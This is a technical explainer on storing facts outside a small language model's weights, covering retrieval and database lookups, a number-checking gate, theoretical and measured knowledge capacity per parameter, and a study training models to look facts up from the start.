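# Keeping facts outside a small language model's weights, with retrieval tools and external gates to enforce truth

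## The proposal and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. The facts it has memorised are stored in its weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. A model with few weights has little room for facts, and it often makes up something plausible when it lacks one. One proposal for small models is to keep the facts in an external store, meaning a database or document collection, and have the model look them up there. A gate, which is a check outside the model, then determines which statements reach the reader. The more ambitious version also uses the statements that pass the gate as training material.

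"Small" has no agreed definition for language models. Quanta Magazine puts the upper limit for recent small models at around 10 billion parameters, while in this proposal "small" means up to about 8 billion. Models of that size can run on a laptop or a phone, which is much of their appeal.

How a system handles a question with several published answers depends a good deal on how it is built. GDP growth in the Philippines in 2024 is one example. The first official figure was 5.6%, as given in the Philippine Department of Finance's *PH economy maintained steady growth in 2024 despite challenges*. The country's statistics agency raised it to 5.7% on 3 April 2025, according to Flores (2025), in *Philippines revises Q4 2024 GDP up to 5.3% y/y*. The higher figure still stood in January 2026, when Castillo (2026), in *Philippine GDP growth print lowered to 3.9% in 3rd quarter*, compared it with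 the growth expected for 2025. The World Bank's database has returned 5.69201612823412.

### Answering from memory

The simplest system uses only its weights. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words or numbers. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Next-token training sets the weights. The training program runs through existing text, and at each position the model has to predict the token that actually follows. A quantity called the loss measures how badly it did:

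$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Suppose the text reads "the economy grew by 5.6%" and the figure is a single token. The figure adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and does this over trillions of tokens. The formula doesn't separate facts from language, so the model lowers its loss both by learning that a percentage tends to follow "grew by" and by memorising that the percentage was 5.6.

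So the model's answer from memory depends on which documents were in its training text and how often each figure appeared there. If the text ends before April 2025, the only official figure in it is 5.6%. If it runs later, it contains both figures, and the older one may well appear more often. The model may also output a number that no agency published, such as 6%, which *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) uses as its example of an error.

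Developers can change a model's weights after the main training run by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of compute and can make the model worse at things it already did well. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) need less compute. They freeze each large table of weights $W$ and add to it the product of two thin tables, $W + BA$, training only $B$ and $A$. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that can mean training about 65,000 numbers (at rank 8) instead of nearly 17 million.

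In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more likely, so the model doesn't need a fixed text to imitate. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described training against automatically verifiable rewards, such as those for mathematics and code puzzles, as the major new training stage of 2025. A scoring program can often check a puzzle's answer using the puzzle itself, but to check a growth rate it needs the right number from another source, so even this kind of training needs a store of facts.

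### Looking the figure up

Retrieval means fetching material from an external store and adding it to the model's input before it answers. If the store is a database, the model writes a lookup, which is a structured request for a specific item. In a demonstration by Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, the model requested the indicator for annual GDP growth, the country code for the Philippines and the year 2024. The database returned 5.69201612823412, and the model wrote that growth was 5.69%. If the store holds documents, a search program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

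Facts kept in a database are easy to update. When the statistics agency revises its figure, someone edits one row, and the model's weights don't have to change.

There is also reason to expect a model to copy facts from its input more reliably than it recalls them from its weights. In an interview of 17 October 2025 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), Karpathy said that a model has only a "hazy recollection" of its training data, because training compresses trillions of tokens into a few billion numbers, whereas text in the input is directly available, like the contents of working memory. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token it saw in training, against about 320 kilobytes of working storage for each token in its input. The comparison is loose, since a kilobyte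 of working storage is not a kilobyte of facts, but the gap is about 35 million-fold, so the looseness is unlikely to account for all of it.

Looking facts up introduces its own errors. The model may never send the request, or it may send the wrong one. For example, a request for the fourth quarter instead of the full year would return 5.3%, a correct official figure that answers a different question. The model may also receive the right figure and write a different one. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) try to train a model from the start to look values up, by leaving those values out of the training loss.

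### Checking the figure before display

A third system, Solatorio's Proof-Carrying Numbers protocol, adds a gate. The model must attach to each number the identifier of the database record it came from, and a separate program compares the number with that record before the reader sees it marked as verified. The gate is fail-closed, so a number counts as unverified unless it passes this comparison.

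In the demonstration, the interface put a warning next to 5.69, a figure economists would accept, because the rule required exact equality and 5.69 does not equal 5.69201612823412. If the two numbers only had to agree after rounding to one decimal place, 5.69 would pass and the outdated 5.6 would fail. Rounding to the nearest whole number would let 6 pass, but also 5.6. A "5.7" written from memory with no record attached gets no mark under any of these rules, although it is the official figure.

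In the same output, the model also wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, although the year was over and the figure was an estimate of what had happened. The gate compares only numbers, so it would not have caught this error under any rounding rule.

This section distinguishes a statement's support, its truth and the judgement behind it. A statement is supported if a source backs it, but it is true only if it matches the world. A supported statement can therefore be false, as 5.6% would have been if the database had missed the April revision. Judgement covers choices such as whether to look something up, whether the evidence is sufficient, how to weigh conflicting sources, and when to abstain (decline to answer). A model that gives 5.7% from memory, without checking a figure that agencies routinely revise, has made a true statement but shown poor judgement. Solatorio claims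 only that the protocol establishes support, meaning that a statement matches a chosen source.

The usual scores for these systems also differ in what they measure. Exact match, in its plain form, is the share of questions on which the model's answer is the same string as a reference answer, but studies adapt it. Zhao and colleagues have the model complete short statements such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", where the reference answer is "actor". They count a match if the reference word appears anywhere in the first five words the model produces. This rule allows extra words around the reference word but rejects true answers that don't contain it. Sahni is best known as a screenwriter, yet a model that continues with "screenwriter" and stops gets no credit.

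FActScore evaluates longer texts by breaking them into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and reporting the share that a trusted source supports. Zhao and colleagues applied it to biographies that models wrote on request. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 40.5% before a penalty for length, so about three in five of its claims lacked support in the source. Some of those claims may still have been true, because a trusted source can be incomplete.

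### The goal and its history

Karpathy has given the clearest first-hand argument for deliberately removing knowledge from a small model. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that training on internet text both fills a model with knowledge and builds the circuits that solve problems. He would keep the circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove much of the knowledge. He wants models to "have less memory so that they have to look things up".

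Besides saving space, he suspects that memorised text distracts a model and makes it rely on what it has already seen. He thinks people benefit from having poor memories because they have to find general patterns instead. He guessed that in twenty years a core of about a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation, looking up facts when it had to. But some basic curriculum of knowledge has to stay in the weights, he argued, because a model that looked up everything could not reason internally.

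Karpathy, an experienced engineer, offered these ideas as hunches. The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that the two jobs can be separated so cleanly. A model may be able to use a technique only because it has stored many examples of its use, in which case removing the examples would remove the skill too. He adds that good reasoning may need broad abstractions, which larger models seem to form more readily than small ones. If either worry is right, a small model could have perfect access to facts and still handle them badly.

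The idea of outside memory is older than the phrase "cognitive core". Nearest-neighbour language models stored the whole training text. Before predicting each token, they searched that text for contexts similar to the current one and blended the tokens that had followed those contexts into the prediction. Zhao and colleagues object that this requires a lookup for every token, whether or not it depends on a fact. RAG followed in 2020, and RETRO (2022) built retrieval into the network's layers. Toolformer (2023) had a model write trial calls to tools such as a search engine or a calculator, kept the calls whose results made the text that followed easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on them. This was already a form of training on outputs that pass a check, although the check tested whether a call helped prediction and did not directly test truth.

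### Five premises

The full proposal, with its store, its gate and its training on what passes, rests on five premises.

1. Small models cannot hold enough facts in their weights. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove a version of this: if the facts follow no pattern, the number of parameters a model needs grows in proportion to the number of facts. How many facts are "enough" depends on the use, and a theorem can't settle that.

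2. Looking up is a skill that does not grow with the number of facts. To find someone's birthplace, a model copies the name from the question into a request, and the copying is the same whether the database covers a thousand people or a billion. Houliston and colleagues prove this too, for questions in a fixed format and a database that answers every well-formed request correctly. Real users do not write in a fixed format.

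3. The model uses what it finds. If the weights favour 5.6% and the database returns 5.7%, the database has to win. Zhao and colleagues observed that small models with RAG often struggle to make use of the passages in front of them, and that irrelevant passages can distract them.

4. A gate catches the errors that remain. For that, the gate needs a source to compare with, a rule for what counts as a match, and statements in a form it can compare. Solatorio's gate has all of these for single numbers in a database and, as the word "projected" showed, for nothing else in the sentence.

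5. Training on what passes leaves good judgement in the weights. This is the boldest of the five. A training example that someone keeps because its answer passed a gate is a gate-passed target, and the gate has normally inspected only the answer. One model may read 5.7% off the database; another may ignore the database and guess 5.7%. If the gate compares only the final number with the record, it passes both, and the second example teaches guessing.

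The premises need separate tests, in this order, because success at one is little evidence of success at the next. A model can send correct requests and still misread the results, and a gate can work as designed while the examples it accepts train the model into the wrong habit.

The growth figure is an easy case for all of them. Its sources disagreed, 5.6% against 5.7%, but the statistics agency revises its estimates under an approved policy that follows international practice, as Castillo notes, so there is an agreed way to tell which figure replaces which. A contested question, such as how much of the 2024 growth was the government's doing, has no such procedure. Credible economists could give different answers, and no revision is due that would settle the matter. The model can still look up what each economist wrote. The problem is mainly with the gate and the training that follows it.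 A gate can confirm that an economist made a claim, but it has no reference value for checking the claim itself. If the gate's designer picks one side as the reference, training on what passes will teach the model that side's answer as though it were a fact.

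## How many facts a small model can store

Premises 1 and 2 concern storage and lookup. Houliston and colleagues proved a version of each and trained models to see how well the proofs describe practice. Their paper appears in the 2026 programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, under a new title, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

A fact here is a name, an attribute and a value, for example "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany". A dataset gives exactly one value for each pair of name and attribute. A model has learned the dataset if it returns the right value for every pair.

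### The counting argument

A yes-or-no attribute for three people has eight possible sets of answers. Each setting of a model's weights produces one set, so a model with only seven possible weight settings can't produce all eight.

The general proof is the same count with bigger numbers. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ settings. If there are $|N|$ names, and attribute $a$ has $|V_a|$ possible values, the number of possible datasets is the product of all the $|V_a|$, raised to the power $|N|$. The number of settings must be at least as large as the number of datasets. Taking logarithms of both gives

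$$P \geq \frac{|N|}{b} \sum_{a} \log_2 |V_a|$$

The number of parameters therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of names. The proof assumes nothing about how the network works or is trained, so a better training method can't get around this limit. But it does assume the worst case, in which the model must be able to learn every possible dataset, including ones with no pattern.

Houliston and colleagues tested this on made-up biographies with 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. One person's four facts take 2.81 + 14.04 + 7.73 + 6.64 bits, or about 31.2 in total, nearly half of it for the birth date. The average is 7.8 bits per fact.

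At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, the bound is about half a parameter per fact. Trained models use far more parameters per fact than this, so estimating what a real model can hold requires measurements as well as the theorem.

### How much a parameter holds in practice

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual information a trained model stores. They generated biographies of up to 20 million people, choosing birth cities, universities, employers and other details at random, so they knew how many bits of information the text contained. They then used the probabilities that a trained model gave to the correct values to calculate how many of those bits it had stored. With 200 possible birth cities, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 1/200 has stored nothing about it, while a model that gives it a probability of 1 has stored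 7.6 bits.

The models stored close to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes, as long as each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, storing a 7.8-bit fact takes about 3.9 parameters. Houliston and colleagues' own models needed about twice as many. Their fitted line has a slope of 8.14, and they label the horizontal axis as the number of facts, not people, so the slope means 8.14 parameters per fact, or just under 1 bit per parameter. Too little repetition probably explains much of the difference. Their longest training runs used 100,000 batches of 128 examples, which is 400 appearances per fact when there are 32,000 facts.

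The table below applies Allen-Zhu and Li's results to a model with 8 billion parameters and facts of 7.8 bits each. The last column is arithmetic and assumes that their results hold for a model of this size. "Junk" means training text without useful knowledge.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Facts in 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 appearances per fact | 2 | 2.1 billion |
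| The same, with weights rounded to 4 bits afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 billion |
| 100 appearances per fact | 1 | 1 billion |
| 100 appearances, with seven parts junk to one part useful text | 0.05 | 50 million |
| The same, with a marker at the start of all useful text | 0.5 | 0.5 billion |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, although they only roughly guessed how much knowledge those texts contain. If they are right, premise 1 is false for many ordinary uses.

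Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They also found that capacity grows linearly with model size, but they judged it very hard for a model of common size to memorise all public facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) quotes their estimate that memorising Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model with about 1,000 billion parameters, trained for 100 passes over the data. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in training. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that Lu and colleagues' analysis shows recall still improving up to 1,000 passes.

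Repetition looks like a tighter limit than space for a rare fact. A growth rate between −10% and 10%, to one decimal place, takes less than 8 bits. Any small model has room for the Philippine figure, but its training text is unlikely to repeat that figure a thousand times. A small model will still lack many of the facts that users ask for, so the practical case for an external store holds, though for a somewhat different reason from the one in the theorem.

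### Does the 2-bit figure hold up?

Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer networks far more thoroughly than earlier researchers had, making up to 40,000 passes over random facts and searching for the best training settings. From 45 to 49,920 facts, the minimum width a network needed to recall every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

The counting argument still holds, because the small parameter counts leave out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each person or thing in the data. At 49,920 facts, the rest of the network has 4,617 parameters and the facts contain about 700,000 bits, which would be 152 bits per parameter. Computers usually store a parameter in 32 bits or fewer, so most of the information has to be in the table, which makes up 99% of the model at that size. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits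 per parameter at their six largest dataset sizes. They used forty times as much repetition as Allen-Zhu and Li and gained less than a fifth of a bit per parameter.

A theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato shows that roughly $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to memorise $N$ facts. A million arbitrary yes-or-no facts contain a million bits, so a thousand parameters could hold them only if each stored about a thousand bits.

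Morris and colleagues found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random sequences instead of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* combines this with the 2-bit figure into a range of 2 to 4. At 4 bits, a fact from the biographies would take about 2 parameters instead of 3.9, and the number of parameters needed would still grow in proportion to the number of facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for a low-rank adapter on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. This is a lower bound, because the training was short and the measure leaves out sequences that the adapter has only partly learned.

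Low-precision weights could matter more for small models, since developers often use them to fit a model onto a phone or laptop. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models of up to 50 million parameters in which most weights could take only three values. At 25 million parameters, such a model had 9% of the knowledge capacity of an otherwise identical 16-bit model, but its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 1.58 times as high. A developer who measured only perplexity could easily have missed how few facts the model could store.

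Three-valued weights do not seem to be the direct cause of the low capacity. The larger models learned many of the facts and then lost them during training, and a different learning-rate schedule raised capacity 2.7 times at 25 million parameters. Two bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable estimate for a well-trained model with 8-bit or 16-bit weights, but it is unreliable for heavily compressed models.

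### A network that can look up any number of facts

Houliston and colleagues prove their result about lookups by describing a suitable transformer (the standard network design for language models) and explaining what its layers would compute. The network would answer the question "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" as follows.

1. **Read the attribute.** The network compares the opening words, "Where was", with the stored opening for each attribute. The match tells it that the question is about a birthplace.
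2. **Start the request.** Each attribute has its own fixed wording, so the network can write "FIND birthplace FOR" from its weights.
3. **Copy the name.** The network has the positions of the opening words and the question mark, and its weights hold the length of the closing wording for this attribute. Subtracting gives the length of the name. It then copies the name one token at a time, each time looking back the same distance in the text.
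4. **Copy the value.** The database returns "Germany", and the network copies it into "Thierry de Sienne was born in Germany".

Eight transformer blocks, each a pair of layers, are enough for this. The network has to store something for each attribute, so its width grows in proportion to the number of attributes, $|A|$. Its total parameter count is $O(|A|^2)$, meaning at most a constant times $|A|^2$, regardless of the number of names.

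The proof requires each attribute's question to have its own opening words. "Where was Thierry de Sienne educated?" would break it because that question shares an opening with the birthplace question. Houliston and colleagues say that a longer proof could drop this condition. A related condition is that one attribute's opening can't contain another's, and they could drop it entirely only by restricting the names instead.

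The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also defines the right answer as whatever the database contains, so a network that copied an outdated figure from the database would still get a perfect score.

### What happened in training

Houliston and colleagues first trained networks with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters and recorded how many parameters a network needed to answer at least 95% of questions correctly. The parameters needed kept rising with the number of facts for networks that answered from memory, but levelled off once there were about 1,000 facts for networks that could query a database.

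They found the reason by testing the networks on databases that were not in the training data. Networks trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse on these than a model that gives the same answer to every question. These networks had memorised the training facts even though they had a lookup tool. With more training facts, accuracy on new databases rose sharply because the networks had learned the general rule for writing a lookup request.

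A model can appear to have learned to use a database when it has memorized its contents, and a test on the same facts won't reveal the difference. The threshold of 1,000 probably depends on the size of the network and the format of the questions, so there is little reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

They then fine-tuned six existing models, ranging from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on 500 to 50,000 facts. To check for side effects, they used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four ways to complete a passage. Memorising facts lowered the scores, especially in smaller models and with larger sets of facts. Even the larger models scored lower beyond 10,000 facts. Learning to look facts up barely lowered the scores, and with 500 facts every model kept at least 98% of its original score.

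Models also learned lookup quickly. As long as the dataset was large enough to make a model use the tool at all, it learned the form of the request in fewer than 20 training steps, regardless of the number of facts. However, training could be slightly unstable, so it helped to stop early. Each answer also takes longer to produce, since the model has to write a request and wait for the result.

Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage from memorising to limited capacity and to new updates interfering with old knowledge. Limited capacity seems unlikely to explain much of the damage. Fifty thousand facts of 7.8 bits each make 390,000 bits, which at 2 bits per parameter would need 195,000 parameters, or about 0.14% of the smallest model. Even if that model was already full, making room for these facts should not reduce its general ability much.

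Interference seems the more likely cause. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of sentences with the same structure can change weights it uses for other things, and mixing ordinary text into the training might reduce this. So the experiment is good evidence against adding facts to a small model by plain fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that the model had no room for them.

### Where facts end and skills begin

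The two theorems suggest a rough way to separate facts from skills. A model needs more parameters for each fact it stores, but a skill needs only a fixed number, however many cases it applies to. For example, a model that has learned to copy names into requests can do so with any name.

Real facts don't separate so cleanly, because they follow patterns. Houliston and colleagues give the example that a Japanese person is more likely to be over 60 than a Kenyan is. To test the effect, they used family names to assign birthplaces, addresses and occupations in their biographies, so that relatives were more likely to share them. The stronger the link between the family name and these details, the fewer parameters the models needed.

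Those three attributes account for 17.2 of the 31.2 bits per person. If ten relatives share all three, the model needs to store those 17.2 bits only once for the family, and the average falls to about 15.8 bits per person. The total still grows in proportion to the number of families, so patterns reduce the storage that facts require but don't eliminate it.

Basareh and colleagues found similar savings for facts that follow from other facts. In one dataset, if A was related to B, then B was related to A in the same way. In another, one relation combined two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". From 360 facts upwards, both kinds of data needed narrower networks than random facts did, but only after a thorough search for good training settings. When the search covered only the learning rate and batch size, structured facts needed networks as wide as random ones did. Whether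 a model stores a rule or a list therefore depends on its training as well as the data.

Keeping facts out of the weights could also prevent a model from learning some skills. For example, a model learns to guess someone's birthplace from their surname by training on facts about individual people. If a developer removes those facts from the training text, the model may never learn the pattern. Goedecke raises a similar concern about removing examples of a technique.

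Other kinds of knowledge are even harder to assign to either the weights or an outside store. Houliston and colleagues ask whether a theorem is a fact or a consequence of axioms. A model could in principle look up Pythagoras's theorem or derive it, but someone stuck on a proof often doesn't know which theorem they need, so they can't request it by name. Common sense has a similar problem. A database could store "wet floors are slippery", but a model would have to identify the floor as possibly relevant before looking there.

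*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily compressed small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. This is some evidence that a model can lose knowledge and stay fluent, which is mildly encouraging for Karpathy's idea of a core without the facts. But such a model could also put a technical term into a request or an answer without knowing enough to tell whether it was the right one.

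Developers have to choose which knowledge to keep in the weights, and some training methods, such as LaCy, make that choice token by token. The counting argument helps most with the clearest cases. Birth dates, phone numbers and quarterly statistics take up a lot of capacity, are hard to guess and are easy to request by name, so they are good candidates for an external store. Knowledge that a model uses in most sentences, or needs in order to notice a question, is better kept in the weights.

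### What a model must know to write a request

Even in the theorem, some knowledge stays in the weights. The network stores the opening words, the closing words and the request format for every attribute, but not the individual facts, so its size depends on the number of attributes.

A model needs more than column headings to answer real questions. Suppose a user asks, "Has the Philippine economy recovered from the pandemic?" The question identifies the country but not an attribute or a year, so the model can't form a complete request by copying words from it. The model must have learned that GDP is a sensible measure of recovery, that the level of GDP matters more here than its growth rate, and that 2019 is a reasonable year to compare with. It then has to make at least two requests and compare the results.

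A user may also refer to something indirectly or by an ambiguous name. If the user writes "the country whose capital is Manila", the model must either know the country or look it up first. Two people may share a name, but the formal definition rules out this case by allowing only one value for each name and attribute.

A better tool can take over some of this work. For instance, a database can supply a list of its indicators, and a search program can match a description to a name. But the model still has to choose from the list, which requires at least a rough representation of what the indicators measure. It could look up the definitions too, but to use them it would need the meanings of their words in its weights. The model therefore has to rely on its weights for something, which is close to Karpathy's argument for keeping a basic curriculum there.

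Background knowledge also helps a model catch mistakes. If someone had entered growth of 5.69% without the decimal point, the database would return 569%. A model that has stored roughly how fast economies grow could flag the figure or try another source. A model without that knowledge could look up the normal range, but only if something else prompted it to check.

Neither theorem gives an estimate of how many parameters this background takes, since the eight-block network never needs it.

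## Training a model to look facts up

Houliston and colleagues taught lookups to models that had already memorised many facts, whereas Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, they trained small models from scratch on text in which a database lookup comes just before each marked fact. They call the result a Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM), but the 2025 version of the paper used the name "Large Memory" for the same design.

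### Marking facts in the training text

Zhao and colleagues divide facts into the same three parts as Houliston and colleagues, but call the name an "entity" and the attribute a "relation". For example, one triplet is "Napoleon", "Birth Date" and "August 15, 1769". Triplets aren't marked in ordinary text, so Zhao's team took three steps to build a program that could find them in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

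1. GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, marked the facts in 1,000 documents and wrote a lookup for each.
2. A "corrector", which is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters after brief fine-tuning on such markings, measured how predictable each lookup was. Zhao and colleagues threw away the 10% with the highest loss.
3. An "annotator", a second copy of the same Llama model, trained on the cleaned documents and then marked the whole corpus.

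The appendix gives larger numbers for the first step: 2,000 passages for the annotator and 19,000 for the corrector.

The filter is there because GPT-4o reads a whole passage before marking it. It could, for example, place a request for "Napoleon, Year of Final Defeat" right after "In" at the start of a sentence. A model that writes from left to right can't predict at that point that the year of a defeat is coming, so it would learn nothing useful from the example.

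The marked facts also became the database. It holds 54.6 million triplets, with 9.5 million different entities and 8.5 million relations. There are almost as many relations as entities because the annotator could make up relation names as it went along. In the theorem about lookups, by contrast, the network stores a fixed wording for each of a limited number of attributes. No small model can learn 8.5 million exact names, so the system has to accept requests that are only roughly right.

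### Leaving the values out of the loss

Training is ordinary next-token prediction with one change:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The mask $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens that the database returns and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for every other token. It applies to the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" as follows.

| Piece of the annotated sentence | Who supplies it when the model is in use | Counts in the loss |
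|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Model | Yes |
| A marker that opens a lookup | Model | Yes |
| Napoleon, a separator, Birth Date | Model | Yes |
| A marker that asks for the value | Model | Yes |
| August 15, 1769 | Database | No |
| A marker that closes the lookup | Lookup program | No |
| August 15, 1769. | Model | Yes |

The date appears twice, but only the second appearance counts towards the loss, and the model can get it right by copying the first from a few tokens earlier. If the date were a single token, guessing it with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would add 6.9 to the loss, while copying it with a probability of 0.99 would add 0.01. Memorising the date could therefore reduce the loss very little further.

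In use, the model writes until it produces the marker that triggers a lookup. The lookup program uses a separate small network to turn the request into a vector (a list of numbers), and the network gives similar wordings similar vectors. The program compares this vector with those of the stored entries and returns the value of the closest entry if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, is at least 0.6. A request for "Napoleon, Birthday" can therefore find "Napoleon, Birth Date". Below 0.6, the program returns "unknown" and the model continues writing, although it was not trained to handle that word.

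Zhao and colleagues also tried forcing the model to write only requests that exist in the database. This guarantees an exact match, but FActScore fell from 31.9% to 23.5% for their largest model.

The annotator took each value from the words that follow it, so in training the returned value nearly always agrees with the text. The model therefore gets a lot of practice at copying values but almost no practice at rejecting a bad one.

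### Results against models of the same size

Each LMLM has a control with the same architecture, trained on the same Wikipedia text without the lookups. The table shows results for the largest pair, with 382 million parameters each, and for Meta's Llama 2 as a comparison. T-REx tests how well a model completes short statements such as the one about Jaideep Sahni. PopQA here means 1,399 questions about little-known people and things.

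| Model | FActScore (%) | T-REx exact match (%) | PopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same LMLM without its database | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The LMLM comes close to Llama 2, a model 18 times its size, on the first two tests and is far ahead on the third. The control is the better comparison, because Llama 2 learned from broad web text, while Wikipedia supplied the LMLM's training text, its database and the reference for FActScore. The LMLM made slightly more claims per biography than the control (33.7 against 32.4), so its gain doesn't come from writing less. About two-thirds of the LMLM's claims still lacked support.

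These scores also give little evidence of whether the model would look something up on its own. For the biographies, Zhao and colleagues raised the probability of the lookup markers to encourage requests, and for T-REx they forced a lookup at the blank. The results therefore show how much a lookup helps once it happens.

The T-REx result suggests that the training kept facts out of the weights to some extent, because without its database the LMLM scored 13.5 points below the control. The FActScore result is much less convincing, because the difference there was only 1.2 points and the smallest LMLM beat its control even without a database, 14.9% to 10.7%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights.

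The LMLM showed no measurable loss of general language ability. It averaged 37.8% on five tests of language understanding, and the control averaged 37.7%. But random guessing gets 30.7%, so the control had little measurable ability to begin with.

Training the LMLM took 1.72 times as much computation as training the control. Annotating the corpus took more computation than training the control and brought the total to about 3.2 times the control's, but it only has to be done once. In use, the LMLM takes 21 milliseconds per token instead of 9.5.

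### Three ways to measure perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. For a model that writes lookups, someone has to decide which tokens to score:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in S} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the original text and $S$ is the set of tokens that count. Zhao and colleagues report three versions, which differ in whether the lookups return the right values and whether the requests count.

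| Version, for the 382-million-parameter model | Values the model receives | Requests count | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | No requests | 7.7 |
| Static | The correct ones | No | 5.2 |
| Normalised | The correct ones | Yes | 6.1 |
| Dynamic | Whatever its own requests return | No | 6.3 |

All three beat the control, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning to look up a fact is easier than memorising it. However, no version both uses live lookups and counts the requests. Counting the requests raises perplexity from 5.2 to 6.1, a factor of about 1.17. Applying the same factor to the dynamic score of 6.3 gives a rough estimate of about 7.4, only a little better than the control's 7.7. For the smallest model, the same calculation gives 14.0 against the control's 14.1. The claim therefore holds clearly when the lookup is sure to return the right value, but only barely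 when it might not.

### The comparison with RAG

Zhao and colleagues also compared an LMLM of 355 million parameters with a RAG system. The LMLM scored higher on FActScore (23.9% against 20.1%) and PopQA (52.0% against 37.5%), but RAG scored higher on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%). They say RAG did better on T-REx because that test's statements come word for word from Wikipedia, which RAG was searching.

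The comparison with the RAG system is a problem because that system uses the GPT-2 model that OpenAI released, rather than one of Zhao and colleagues' own controls. In the earlier version of the paper, they labelled the underlying model "Standard", their name for their controls, but the scores they listed for it before retrieval, 15.2% on FActScore and 28.4% on T-REx, are those of OpenAI's model. Their own control of that size scored 14.4% and 44.9%. The ICLR version labels the row correctly but still describes the comparison as controlled.

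This makes the 3.8-point lead on FActScore hard to interpret. The two systems differ in how they retrieve facts and in what text they trained on, and either difference could explain the lead. Zhao and colleagues' own control was trained only on Wikipedia and was 16.5 points better than OpenAI's model at completing T-REx statements, so it might well have made better use of Wikipedia passages too. The paper doesn't report RAG on that control, so we can't tell. This problem doesn't affect the LMLMs' gains over their own controls.

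### Editing and deleting facts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether editing the database was enough to change an LMLM's answers. Their questions needed several lookups in a row and relied on facts that had changed. With the edited database, the 382-million-parameter LMLM answered 69.6% correctly, against 61.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. The LMLM's score is close to a best case, since it had trained on more than 5,000 similar questions and could query the benchmark's own error-free database.

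The deletion test used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. The aim is to remove 5% of the material and leave a model that behaves as if it had never seen it. TOFU checks this by statistically comparing the model with one trained without the deleted material. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success, meaning that the test found no clear difference. A second score, model utility, measures how well the model still gives the answers it should keep.

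Deleting the entries was enough for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained with the LMLM method, to pass the forgetting test with a p-value of 0.31. Its utility was 0.55. Negative preference optimisation, which trains a model away from the unwanted answers, also passed, with a p-value of 0.14, but utility fell from 0.60 to 0.45. A variant of it kept utility at 0.58 but failed to forget. The utility scores aren't strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues computed part of the LMLM's score on annotated text. Deletion did not lower the LMLM's own utility, which is a more useful result than the comparison between methods.

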